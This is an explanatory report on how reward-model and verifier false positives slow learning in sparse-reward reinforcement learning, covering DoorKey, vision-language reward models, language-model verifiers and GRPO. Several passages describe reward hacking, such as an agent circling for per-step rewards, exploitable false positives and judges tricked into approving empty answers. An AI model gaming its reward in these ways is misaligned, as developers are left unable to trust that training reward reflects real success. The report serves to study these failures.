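# How reward-model false positives affect sample efficiency in sparse-reward reinforcement learning

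## What are false positives, sparse rewards and sample efficiency?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. In many tasks the reward is sparse, meaning the program earns it only by finishing the job, so nearly all of its early attempts earn nothing and it learns slowly. Developers often add a second source of reward, such as a learned model that scores the program's behaviour along the way. These models sometimes reward behaviour that fails the task, an error called a false positive. False positives can change the program's sample efficiency, which is how little experience it needs to reach a given level of real success. Sample efficiency matters when experience is hard to collect, as with a physical robot, or uses a lot of computing time, as with a large language model.

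The running example is DoorKey, a small grid game. According to Farama's *Door Key*, the game's official description, the agent (the learning program) must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. At each step it sees a patch of seven by seven squares and chooses an action, such as turning left or moving forward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it sees into a probability for each action. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the green square or runs out of steps. The agent receives a reward between 0.1 and 1 for success, with more for a faster finish, and 0 for failure. It receives no reward for picking up the key or unlocking the door. For simplicity, this report treats the reward for success as 1 from here on.

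The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with a discount that shrinks later rewards. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a maze that gives a reward of 1 at the exit, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. A run of about 15 steps returns 0.86, and a run of 200 steps returns only 0.13. One agent found the exit early by luck but learned very little from it, and its next episode took so long that the return was effectively zero.

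### Why sparse rewards slow learning

A sparse reward is zero unless the agent completes the task. Suppose an untrained agent reaches the green square in one of every 1,000 episodes on average. It has a 37% chance of getting no reward in its first 1,000 episodes. Until it first reaches the square, the agent gets the same zero reward for carrying the key to the door as for spinning on the spot.

Grid size strongly affects whether agents can learn from the end reward alone. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained DoorKey agents for 3,000 episodes with only that reward. The agents finished with a 99.8% success rate on a five-by-five grid, but only 2.3% on an eight-by-eight grid with the same rules and learning algorithm. Hand-written bonuses for intermediate steps raised success on the larger grid to 100%. An intrinsic reward, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar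 states, did not help there, and success was no higher than 1% at any of the three strengths they tried.

Such bonuses are easy to write for DoorKey. One scheme, in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026), gives 0.2 for the key, 0.4 for the door and 1 for the goal, plus small amounts for moving closer to the next target. But the programmer has to know the right sub-tasks, and the software needs a variable that records whether the agent holds the key. A robot with a camera has no such variable, so a reward model can supply the bonuses instead. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, split a task into written instructions and used a vision-language model, a network trained to match images or video with text, to score how closely the agent's behaviour matched the current instruction.

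Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a gain. With almost no reward, training changes the policy more or less at random, and the time a random walk needs grows with the square of the distance. If the route is split into three equal legs (key, door, goal), each leg would take a ninth of the time of the whole route, so together they would take a third. The argument assumes that the sub-tasks lie along the way to a good policy and that the model rewards them correctly.

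Wang and colleagues describe a run in which a language model wrote a faulty reward function, an ordinary program that gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step. Two hundred forward steps earned 4.0, four times the reward for reaching the green square. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.

### False positives, rates and precision

The table below shows 100,000 attempts by an agent that succeeds once in 1,000. The reward model rewards every success and wrongly rewards 1% of the failures.

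| | Rewarded | Not rewarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task done** | 100 true positives | 0 false negatives | 100 |
| **Task failed** | 999 false positives | 98,901 true negatives | 99,900 |

A false negative is a success that earns no reward. The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of successes that earn a reward, here 100 out of 100. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that earn one, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of rewarded attempts that succeeded, here 100 out of 1,099, or about 9%. The agent therefore collects roughly ten rewards for failing for every one it collects for succeeding. The reward model still scores 0.99 out of a possible 1 on Youden's J, which is TPR minus FPR.

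Now let the agent improve until 1 attempt in 10 succeeds. Of 100,000 attempts, 10,000 succeed and 90,000 fail, the model rewards 900 of the failures, and precision rises to about 92%. Nothing about the model has changed. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, then

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

Precision is therefore lowest at the start of training, when the agent depends most on the extra reward. With 1 success in 1,000, the model's FPR would have to fall to about 0.1% for precision to reach even 50%.

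The dependence on p also makes precision an awkward way to compare reward models. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a language model to write code, once under each of two language-model judges. Both judges had recall above 90%, but the smaller one had lower precision. Training had by then produced a different policy for each judge to score, so some of the gap in precision may come from the policies. The true-positive rate, for its part, can be undefined early in training. As *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) notes, its denominator is zero when a set of attempts contains no successes.

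The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as one judgement. A model that scores every step has many chances to make an error in an episode. With a 1% error rate per step and independent errors, it would reward 63% of failed 100-step episodes at least once. When a model scores sub-tasks, a reward is a false positive only if the agent hasn't completed the sub-task. Rewarding an agent that never touched the key is therefore a false positive, but rewarding one that got the key and later ran out of time is not.

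The arithmetic above holds FPR at 1% while the policy changes. That is reasonable for random errors, which depend only on whether the attempt succeeded. Other errors depend on some feature of the behaviour, such as forward steps in DoorKey or a stock phrase in a written answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of language-model training, calls a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it. FPR then rises during training, which can lead to reward hacking, where the training reward rises while true performance stalls or falls.

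### How a reward changes the policy

Many game and robot agents learn by an actor-critic method. In the terms of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the actor is the policy and the critic is a second function, V, that estimates the return to expect from each state. One round of learning goes like this:

1. The actor picks an action. The environment returns a reward r and a new state.
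2. The method computes an error, δ = r + γV(new state) − V(old state), where γ is the discount factor.
3. The critic's estimate for the old state moves a little in the direction of δ.
4. The actor makes that action more likely if δ was positive and less likely if it was negative.

The error δ is a one-sample estimate of the advantage, which *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines as how much better or worse an action does than the policy's expected return in that state. Subtracting the expected return doesn't change the average direction of the updates, and a good estimate of that return makes individual updates less noisy.

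If V starts at zero everywhere in DoorKey, every δ is zero until the first success. On the winning step r is 1, so δ is 1, and a critic that moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward the target raises the value of the square next to the goal to 0.1. The next time the agent steps onto that square, δ is 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.1, even though r is 0. Over many episodes the estimates spread back to the door and then to the key. Real critics start from arbitrary values, not zeros, and *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) reports that before the first successes in DoorKey the critic's errors mostly reflect noise in its own estimates. A false positive enters at step 2 as part of r, and the formula does not distinguish it from any other reward.

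Language models more often learn by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO doesn't use a critic, which for a language model is typically another model of similar size and is hard to train when only the last token (a word or piece of a word) receives a score. Instead, GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the result as its advantage.

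If the verifier, which automatically judges finished attempts, accepts one of eight responses, the average reward is 1/8. Before division by the group's standard deviation, the accepted response therefore has an advantage of 7/8 and each of the others −1/8. If the verifier rejects or accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, as *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) stresses. But if all eight answers are wrong and the verifier accepts one, this false positive produces an update that pushes the model towards one wrong answer and away from seven others that were no worse.

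### Language models as sparse-reward learners

A language model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single pass or fail at the end. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) puts the useful information in such a reward at no more than one bit per response. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026), a small Llama model trained with GRPO on short Python problems earned zero on 83% of its attempts, and 74% of its groups of four attempts gave no learning signal. If the failures had been spread at random, all four attempts would have failed in only about 47% of groups. The failures were probably concentrated on the hard problems, where the model most needs a signal.

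The resemblance to DoorKey has limits. In a long game each action changes what the agent can do next, and a critic can learn that holding the key is worth something. In the usual setup for language models, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, one prompt and one response make up the whole episode and the reward applies to the response as a unit. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine: one pull, one payout. A false positive in GRPO therefore reinforces every token of a wrong answer equally, but it leaves no inflated estimate in a critic to mislead later episodes. (Language-model agents that work through many rounds of tool use fall somewhere between the two cases.)

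A pretrained model also seldom starts with a success rate of zero. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests how much the starting rate matters, using a video-generating model and a pass-or-fail reward. Over 1,000 training steps, success rose from 66.1% to 72.9% on mazes, but only from 2.4% to 2.5% on FlowFree, a harder puzzle. A judge with full recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision above 99% at the starting rate for mazes and about 71% at the starting rate for FlowFree.

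### Measuring sample efficiency

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) defines sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a fixed score, so an algorithm that needs twice as many samples is half as efficient. In practice, researchers plot performance against experience as a learning curve, then reduce the curve to a single number.

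**Steps to a threshold** is the amount of experience at which the curve first crosses a chosen level, such as 80% success. The choice of level can determine which algorithm wins. *Benchmarking Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example in which one algorithm crosses the lower threshold first but never reaches the higher one. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) records runs that never cross at the full budget, which makes a permanently stuck run look like one that crossed just before the budget ran out. Wang and colleagues mark such runs as never reached, which is more informative, but their count leaves out up to 1,500 trial episodes used to choose the reward function. An agent can also cross by luck, so Patterson and colleagues suggest requiring something like three consecutive measurements above the threshold.

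**Area under the learning curve** sums performance over all of training. It uses all the data but mixes learning speed with final quality. An agent that immediately reaches 60% success and stays there has the same area as one that scores zero for the first 40% of training and 100% afterwards. This is a serious weakness for studying false positives, because a reward model that helps early and then holds the agent back could look harmless.

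**Score at a fixed budget** is the simplest measure of sample efficiency. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) reports Atari scores at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames of play. Reporting scores at several budgets helps show whether an agent is still improving, which a score at a single budget cannot show. In most games, twice the score does not mean twice the skill.

The unit of experience matters for all of these. Patterson and colleagues imagine one agent that explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode and another that finds the goal in 100. The explorer seems to learn much faster when experience is counted in episodes, but the difference may vanish when it is counted in steps. For language models, the response is usually the fair unit, since a group of eight responses uses eight attempts.

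The curve must also show true reward. If it showed the reward used in training, the agent that walked in circles would appear to learn quickly. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets up a task in both a dense-reward and a sparse-reward version, and points out that returns that include intermediate rewards are not directly comparable with returns that don't.

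## Why do reward models reward the wrong behaviour, and how often?

A reward model that scores video measures how closely the agent's behaviour matches a written instruction. It usually has no direct record of whether the agent did the task, so a failed attempt that closely matches the instruction can still score highly.

### How a clip becomes a score

A vision-language model of the usual kind contains two networks. One turns an image or a short clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Developers train the two networks together on captioned images or videos, so that a picture and its own caption get embeddings that point in nearly the same direction. To use the model as a judge, a program takes the embedding of the agent's recent behaviour, a, and the embedding of the instruction, b, and computes the cosine of the angle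 between them:

score = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The score is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose each embedding had two numbers and the one for "pick up the key" were (4, 3). A clip at (3, 4) would score 0.96, and a clip at (4, −3) would score 0.28. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same, and it measures the angle between the embeddings rather than whether the agent now holds the key.

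Huang and colleagues studied two reward models of this kind, one that receives only the latest game frame and one that receives a short run of recent play. Both start at the first instruction of a written walkthrough and add the similarity score to the agent's reward at each step. Once the scores for an instruction add up to 2.0, the model moves on to the next instruction. An agent can therefore get past an instruction it has not carried out by scoring 0.5 on each of four steps.

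### Two faults in similarity scores

One fault, which Huang and colleagues call "state entanglement", is that the score depends too much on words shared between instructions and too little on what changes in the world. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ by one word, so their embeddings are close together, and an agent that takes the blue pill can score well on an instruction to take the red one.

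The other fault, composition insensitivity, affects instructions with several parts. If the instruction is to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, picking up the tool may already earn a high score. The score also depends too little on the order of the steps. If the instruction is to switch off a machine and then service it, an agent that does these steps in reverse may score about as well as one that follows the instruction. The model that receives only the latest frame has no information about the order of earlier steps.

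To test for these faults, the researchers took matching pairs of clips and instructions and altered either the clip or the instruction. They played clips backwards and negated instructions ("do not" do the same thing). They also joined two clips and their two instructions, then swapped the order of the clips or of the instructions, or removed one of them. The models still gave the altered pairs high scores, even though the researchers had trained them with similar pairs as negative examples. This happened in all three games tested: *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari platform game; Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game; and a task from Minigrid, the family of grid games that includes DoorKey.

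Some of these tests are more relevant to a learning agent than others. Walkthroughs seldom include instructions about what not to do, so a reward model's trouble with negation may do the agent little harm. Cutting the instruction short is a weak test, because a clip that shows two tasks still satisfies an instruction for only one of them. Cutting the clip short is more realistic, since an agent often manages the first part of a task long before the second.

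Huang and colleagues also mapped where agents collected rewards during training. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent had to grab a key and escape from a room, agents earned rewards across large areas of the screen, even for falling off cliffs. In games without a fixed camera view, the researchers counted the steps between each reward and the agent reaching its goal. Many rewards came before the goal, which makes them false positives. Minigrid also produced many false negatives, which the researchers attribute to its abstract shapes looking unlike the pictures the model originally learned from.

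### Why good test scores do not carry over to training

The same models had looked accurate on test data. On Crafter, one reached a precision of 98%. This figure is uncertain because the same table gives an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.85, but the listed precision and recall would give 0.98. On Minigrid, the two models the researchers went on to use had a precision of 70% and 73%.

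Precision drops during training partly because the untrained agent rarely succeeds. The false-positive rate can also rise, because the agent does things that aren't in the reward model's training data. Huang and colleagues had about 80,000 pairs of clips and instructions for Crafter and Minigrid and about 300 for *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the clips showed expert play. Experts don't fall off cliffs, so the model's score for a fall depends on which training clips it happens to resemble.

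In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) measured how much failed attempts matter as training data for a robot reward model. When they trained their model only to predict progress in successful demonstrations, it barely separated success from failure in new scenes. On a scale from 0 to 1, its final score averaged 0.08 higher for successes than for failures. The gap grew to 0.24 when they also trained the model to compare pairs of videos, and to 0.32 when those videos included failed attempts.

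Training also steers the policy towards the reward model's errors. Suppose that an odd movement makes up 1 in 1,000 failed attempts and always earns a reward. On a fixed set of test clips, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the false-positive rate. But the reward makes the movement more likely, and if its share of the failures doubled each training round, it would exceed 50% after nine rounds. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Huang and colleagues saw agents settle on the easiest rewarded actions, such as moving in one direction, and neglect harder actions that needed good timing.

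### Error rates for robots

Liang and colleagues counted false positives while a real robot arm was learning. The arm had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table, and a reward model used video to detect success. RoboReward, an earlier model that grades progress from 1 to 5, produced 6 true positives and 45 false positives, a precision of 12%. Robometer, the researchers' own model, produced 18 true positives and no false positives.

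RoboReward often gave its top score when the arm picked up the wrong object. In a second task, where the arm had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on, it often gave the top score when the corn had landed near the pot. Both errors resemble those of similarity scores, although RoboReward predicts a grade directly instead of comparing embeddings.

Each judge influenced the behaviour it then judged, so the counts for the two models come from different attempts. The counts also leave out the failures that each judge correctly rejected, so they cannot be used to calculate a false-positive rate. That rate can be calculated from the results of Liang and colleagues, who ran several judges on recordings of a robot arm doing seven tasks and counted partly completed attempts as failures. The table converts their results into the terms used here.

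| Judge | False positives (share of failures accepted) | False negatives (share of successes rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 23% | 30% |
| RoboReward | 31% | 37% |
| GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model from 2025 | 80% | 0% |
| VLAC, a robot model that also estimates progress | 5% | 90% |

VLAC has the lowest false-positive rate only because it rejected almost everything. Its Youden's J is 0.05, compared with 0.47 for Robometer. Robometer had no false positives with the bowl, but it accepted nearly a quarter of the failures on these tasks. Part of that difference may come from the decision rule, because the researchers converted Robometer's scores into verdicts differently for the recordings.

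Programmed checks make the same kind of error. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, studied simulated episodes that a robot had logged as successes, using a simple check on its own joint readings. Bedi shifted and turned the objects slightly and varied their friction, so that the scripted controller sometimes missed. The simulator's record of where each object ended up gave the true outcome. Of 500 logged successes in each task, 238 (48%) were false in cube transfer and 159 (32%) were false in peg insertion. These are shares of the accepted episodes, so the check's precision was 52% and 68%. The figures depend on how much Bedi disturbed the scene.

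Bedi then trained two detectors to find the false successes, one using joint velocities and the other using a camera image of the final scene. For the cube, the joint detector caught 97% of the false successes and the camera detector caught 99%. For the peg, the joint detector caught only 65%, while the camera detector caught 94%. A failed cube transfer changes the load on the arm and therefore how the joints move, but a peg slightly out of its socket can leave almost no trace in the joint data. Adding force readings made no measurable difference.

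The joint-data results are optimistic. In the cube task, the differences in velocity were around one part in a thousand, and the simulator had no sensor noise to hide them. In the peg task, the controller knew the peg's true position and adjusted the arm to it, which left clues that another controller might not leave. A camera therefore looks like the more useful sensor for catching these errors, but its test was also easy because the detector picked out the object by colour in a clean computer-generated image. Bedi tested only two tasks with a single random seed.

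### Error rates for language models

Verifiers that check language models' answers differ in whether they tend to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report these figures in their survey, citing *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

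At those rates, the language-model verifier would have a precision of 71% if half the answers were correct, but only 22% if a tenth were. The rule-based checker's precision would be 100% in both cases. Its mistakes are mostly rejections of correct answers written in a different form from the answer key. Cai and colleagues give the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the key has 1/3. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* reports the same weakness in open-source checkers across several mathematics datasets. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, add that such checkers give too little credit to alternative or partly correct answers.

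It would be too simple to say that rules reject too much and learned models accept too much. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what a judge checks and who built it, and their survey has exceptions on both sides:

- AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model for mathematics, had a false-positive rate of only 2.0% but rejected 39.2% of correct responses. The wrong responses in that test were artificially corrupted ones, which may be easier to spot than natural mistakes.
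- One rule-based checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.
- The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were really wrong, so the true rate is probably much lower.
- When language models wrote the tests for repairs to existing software, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

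Open-ended questions have no answer key, so developers often have a language model judge answers against a list of criteria, called a rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that a weak judge of this kind had 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives on science questions, and 10.3% and 6.8% on medical ones. They compared its verdicts with those of a panel of stronger models, which can also be wrong. Researchers have also found ways to make many language-model judges approve empty or meaningless answers.

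### Do error rates change as the policy improves?

Most of these rates come from a fixed set of answers, but a policy's answers change throughout training. The clearest evidence that this affects the false-positive rate comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models each solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, and then judge the answers without an answer key. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one.

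Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its wrong solution looks sound. To check this, they had a separate language model look for surface-level errors, and it found fewer in stronger models' answers.

Using a stronger judge did not solve the problem. The difference between GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as judges shrank as the models they were judging improved. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges may do better.

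If a policy in training changed in the same way, the judge's false-positive rate would climb as the policy learned. Precision might still rise, because there would be fewer wrong answers to accept. For example, if the policy's success rate rose from 40% to 80%, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%, and the judge accepted every correct answer, precision would rise from 68% to 83%. A developer who tracked only precision would conclude that the judge was improving, even though Youden's J would fall from 0.68 to 0.17.

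But Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than following one policy through training. The stronger model in their example also belongs to the same family as the judge, which could make its mistakes harder for the judge to detect. This shared family cannot be the whole explanation, since nearly all the judges showed the same trend.

There is less direct evidence from training, and the results depend on the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui and colleagues, 2025), which found that a reward model for individual reasoning steps became less accurate as the policy trained against it. They also cite Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who trained policies on medical rubrics. The share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% with a weak judge but showed no such trend with a strong one.

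Reward accuracy can fall steeply when the reward is based on the policy's own answers. He et al. (2026), also cited in the survey, rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. In one run, the accuracy of the reward fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising.

Error rates may be less likely to rise during training when programmed tests assign the reward. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhang (2026) trained a model against the incomplete MBPP tests, false positives did not increase over 800 steps. The survey therefore treats rising error rates as established for learned and self-generated judges, but only as a hypothesis for judges that compare an answer with a trusted key.

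## How does a false reward mislead an actor-critic agent?

Suppose a reward model scores a DoorKey agent on the instruction "pick up the key", and frames from one corner of the grid match the instruction well. The model gives the agent a reward of 0.1 when it steps into that corner, which is a dead end without a key. An untrained agent enters the corner about once per episode, but it reaches the green square in only one in 1,000 episodes.

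### What the critic learns

The critic's estimates all start at zero, and each visit moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards its target. For now, we ignore anything the agent does after reaching the corner. On the first step into the corner, r is 0.1, so the error δ is 0.1 and the estimate for the square beside the corner rises to 0.01. In the next episode, δ is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09, and the estimate rises to 0.019. It reaches 0.09 after 22 visits and 0.099 after 44.

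Around episode 1,000, the agent steps onto the green square for the first time, and the critic's estimate for the square beside the goal rises from 0 to 0.1. The critic now gives that square the same value as one that doesn't lead to the goal.

The estimate beside the corner is correct for the reward used in training, and it will stay at 0.1. The estimate beside the goal is far too low. It will pass 0.9 only after 22 successes, which would take 22,000 episodes at one success per 1,000 episodes.

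Both estimates also spread backwards, but at very different speeds. With the one-step update, the goal's value moves back one square per success, while the corner's value moves back one square per episode. A start position 50 steps from the goal therefore gets none of the goal's value until about the fiftieth success. Practical methods spread each error over several earlier steps at once, but how far depends on the settings. With the settings that Huang and colleagues list, an error ten steps back keeps less than 1% of its weight in Minigrid and 54% in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

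The actor uses the same δ. During the early visits δ is positive, so the step into the corner becomes more likely. Once the critic's estimate matches the false reward, δ is close to zero and the probability of that step stops rising, but nothing reverses the earlier increase. Steps towards the corner also become more likely, because they end on a square with a higher estimate than the one before.

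### When a small false reward beats a large true one

Discounting favours closer rewards. With γ = 0.95, a false reward of 0.1 at the corner, two steps away, is worth 0.1 × 0.95² = 0.090 to the agent now, while a true reward of 1 at the goal, fifty steps away, is worth 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077. If the agent cannot have both, it gets a higher discounted return in training by going to the corner.

Raising γ to 0.99 makes the true reward worth more than the false one, 0.605 against 0.098. The false reward in the corner would be worth more only if the goal were more than 231 steps away. At 0.95, that threshold is about 47 steps. Huang and colleagues used 0.95 for Crafter and Minigrid and 0.99 for *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the same false reward could outweigh much nearer goals in the first two games.

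Often the agent can collect both the false reward and the goal reward. If the corner is a four-step detour, an agent that visits it and then goes to the goal collects 0.090 + 0.95⁵⁴, or about 0.153, which is more than either reward alone. The best policy for the training reward then still finishes the task, but four steps later. The agent can collect only one of the rewards when the false reward comes from something it cannot undo, such as falling off a cliff, or when collecting the false reward uses up the steps it needs to finish.

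These figures assume a single false reward per episode, but a repeatable one can be worth more than the task. If the agent can step out of the corner and back in, and earns 0.1 on every second step, its discounted total is 0.1 / (1 − 0.95²), or about 1.03. Stepping onto the green square immediately would earn 1 and end the episode, so the agent could collect no more false rewards.

A cap on the total reward for each instruction limits the loop, but it can also let false positives cause a false negative. Huang and colleagues' reward models set this cap at 2.0. If an agent collects all 2.0 points without touching the key, the model moves on to "unlock the door". If the agent later picks up the key, the model is no longer scoring that instruction, so the correct action may earn nothing.

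### How the actor gets captured

The critic's estimates are only half of the problem. The actor also reinforces a behaviour in proportion to how often it already occurs, which works against rare successes. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, derive this for a policy that picks one complete behaviour from a list. Each behaviour y has a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If training one behaviour does not directly affect the scores of the others, the score of y changes at the rate

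push on y = π(y) × A(y),

where π(y) is the probability of the behaviour and A(y) is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward.

The table applies this to a policy that produces the goal behaviour once in 1,000 attempts and a false-positive behaviour once in ten. The false-positive behaviour earns half the reward.

| Behaviour | Probability | Training reward | Advantage | Push |
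|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 0.001 | 1 | 0.949 | 0.00095 |
| Fails but earns a reward | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.449 | 0.0449 |
| All other failures | 0.899 | 0 | −0.051 | −0.0458 |

The goal behaviour has about twice the advantage of the false-positive behaviour, but the false-positive behaviour gets a push about 47 times as strong. Removing the false reward would barely increase the push on the goal behaviour, from 0.00095 to 0.0010, but the goal behaviour would then be the only one with a positive push.

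Because probabilities must add up to 1, a behaviour can become less likely even when training raises its score. Suppose the other failures are many different behaviours, each very rare. Their scores then barely change, and as the false-positive behaviour becomes more likely, both they and the goal behaviour become less likely. By the time the false-positive behaviour makes up 90% of attempts, the goal behaviour has fallen from 1 in 1,000 attempts to roughly 1 in 9,000. The policy then has about a 90% chance of never reaching the goal in a batch of 1,000 attempts, in which case that batch doesn't train it to reach the goal more often.

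The policy can recover in principle. When it chooses the false-positive behaviour nearly 100% of the time, the average reward is close to 0.5, so the false positive has almost no advantage left and the goal behaviour has an advantage of about 0.5. But recovery is slow because the expected update toward the goal behaviour scales with that advantage multiplied by the behaviour's tiny probability. If only these two behaviours remained, each halving of the goal behaviour's probability while the false positive took over would roughly double the time the policy needs to recover.

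### How long can the stall last?

Shang and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that the delay can be arbitrarily long. They consider a best output, an output with a middling reward, and a set of bad outputs whose rewards are below the policy's starting average. They compare training on these rewards with training on the same rewards except that the middling output gets the lowest reward. For any length of time T, if the initial policy produces the best output rarely enough, training with the middling reward takes at least T longer to reach nearly the best reward.

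In this theorem the middling reward is correct. A corollary covers false positives by swapping the true and training rewards, so that the middling output is a failure and is half good only under the training reward. The policy changes in the same way in both cases because the update depends only on the training reward. A false positive can therefore cause the stall even if it earns less than success.

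The proof applies to an idealised learner:

- The task is a bandit problem with one prompt, so there is no sequence of states and no critic.
- The learner has the exact average update, with no sampling noise, and takes infinitely small steps.
- Training one output does not directly raise or lower the score of another.
- The bad outputs together start with at most a tenth of the probability, and the best output is very rare. The middling output must therefore start with nearly 90% or more.

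The last condition excludes the example in the table, where the false-positive behaviour started at 10%. The theorem shows that a policy that already strongly favours the middling output first moves even further towards it, and that the best output loses probability in the process.

"Arbitrarily long" also needs qualifying, because training becomes very slow with or without the middling reward as p, the starting probability of the best output, shrinks. The proof gives a time of at least some constant times p^(−14/13) with the middling reward, and at most another constant times p^(−1) without it. Ignoring the constants, the ratio between the two bounds grows only tenfold each time p falls by a factor of ten trillion. The real ratio may be much larger, since the first bound is a minimum and the second a maximum, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

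In a controlled experiment that matched the theory, Shang and colleagues gave the best output a reward of 1, the middling output 0.8 and the rest −1. The policy first concentrated on the middling output and stagnated. When the middling output got −1 instead, the policy moved straight to the best output. The difference grew as they made the best output rarer. They saw similar trends when they estimated the updates from samples.

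Initial variation in reward was higher with the middling reward, so low initial variation is not the cause. The variation collapsed later, when nearly every sample was the same middling output. In GRPO, the same collapse would produce groups in which every response has the same score and therefore no advantage.

How long the policy stalls depends partly on how similar the outputs are. If a change that favours the middling output also lowers the score of the best one, the stall lasts longer and the policy may never reach the best output. If the two are alike, favouring the middling output need not block progress. Neural networks share weights across behaviours, so in DoorKey a false reward for nearly picking up the key would probably do less harm than one for sitting in the far corner.

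Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model, using programmed checks to score its responses. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that carried two extra constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if the response met both. If success means meeting both, a reward of 0.5 for meeting only one is a false positive. When the model started out much better at one constraint than the other, the half rewards could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the two constraints were about equally hard, both versions tended to work well. But in some cases with a large gap in difficulty, the half rewards worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the model's starting probabilities of meeting each constraint do not fully determine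 which reward works better.

### A convergence theorem from 2023

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, tried to prove the slowdown for actor-critic agents directly. Their subject is game agents that get extra rewards for following written instructions. They divide policies into those that reach the goal, those that only partly match the instructions but still earn false rewards, and the rest, which earn nothing. Their Theorem 4.1 gives the actor's update as

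∇[Q(s,a) π(a|s)] = c × R_false × ∇π(a|s) + (R_goal − R_false) × P_goal × ∇π(a|s).

Q(s,a) is the critic's estimate of the return after action a in state s. R_goal is the average return of policies that reach the goal, and R_false is the average return of policies that earn false rewards. P_goal is the probability of a policy that reaches the goal, and c is the combined probability of both kinds of policy. The factor ∇π(a|s) is the change to the network's weights that makes action a more likely in state s.

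Huang and colleagues interpret the second term as the useful part of the update. Its rate is the difference between the two returns, so it shrinks as false rewards grow. They interpret the first term as a deviation from the right direction, and it grows with the false rewards. With the values from the table above (R_goal = 1, R_false = 0.5, P_goal = 0.001 and c = 0.101), the useful term is 0.0005, half of what it would be without false rewards, and the deviation is 0.0505.

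Both terms multiply the same factor, ∇π(a|s), so they must point in the same direction, and neither can be a deviation from the other. Their sum is 0.051 × ∇π(a|s), where 0.051 is the policy's average return. Larger false rewards increase this average, which on its own would make the update larger, not slower.

The derivation wrongly replaces Q(s,a) with the average return of the whole policy. That average is the same for every action, so the formula no longer shows whether an action leads to the goal or to a false reward. The calculation of the actor's update avoids this error because it keeps a separate advantage for each behaviour.

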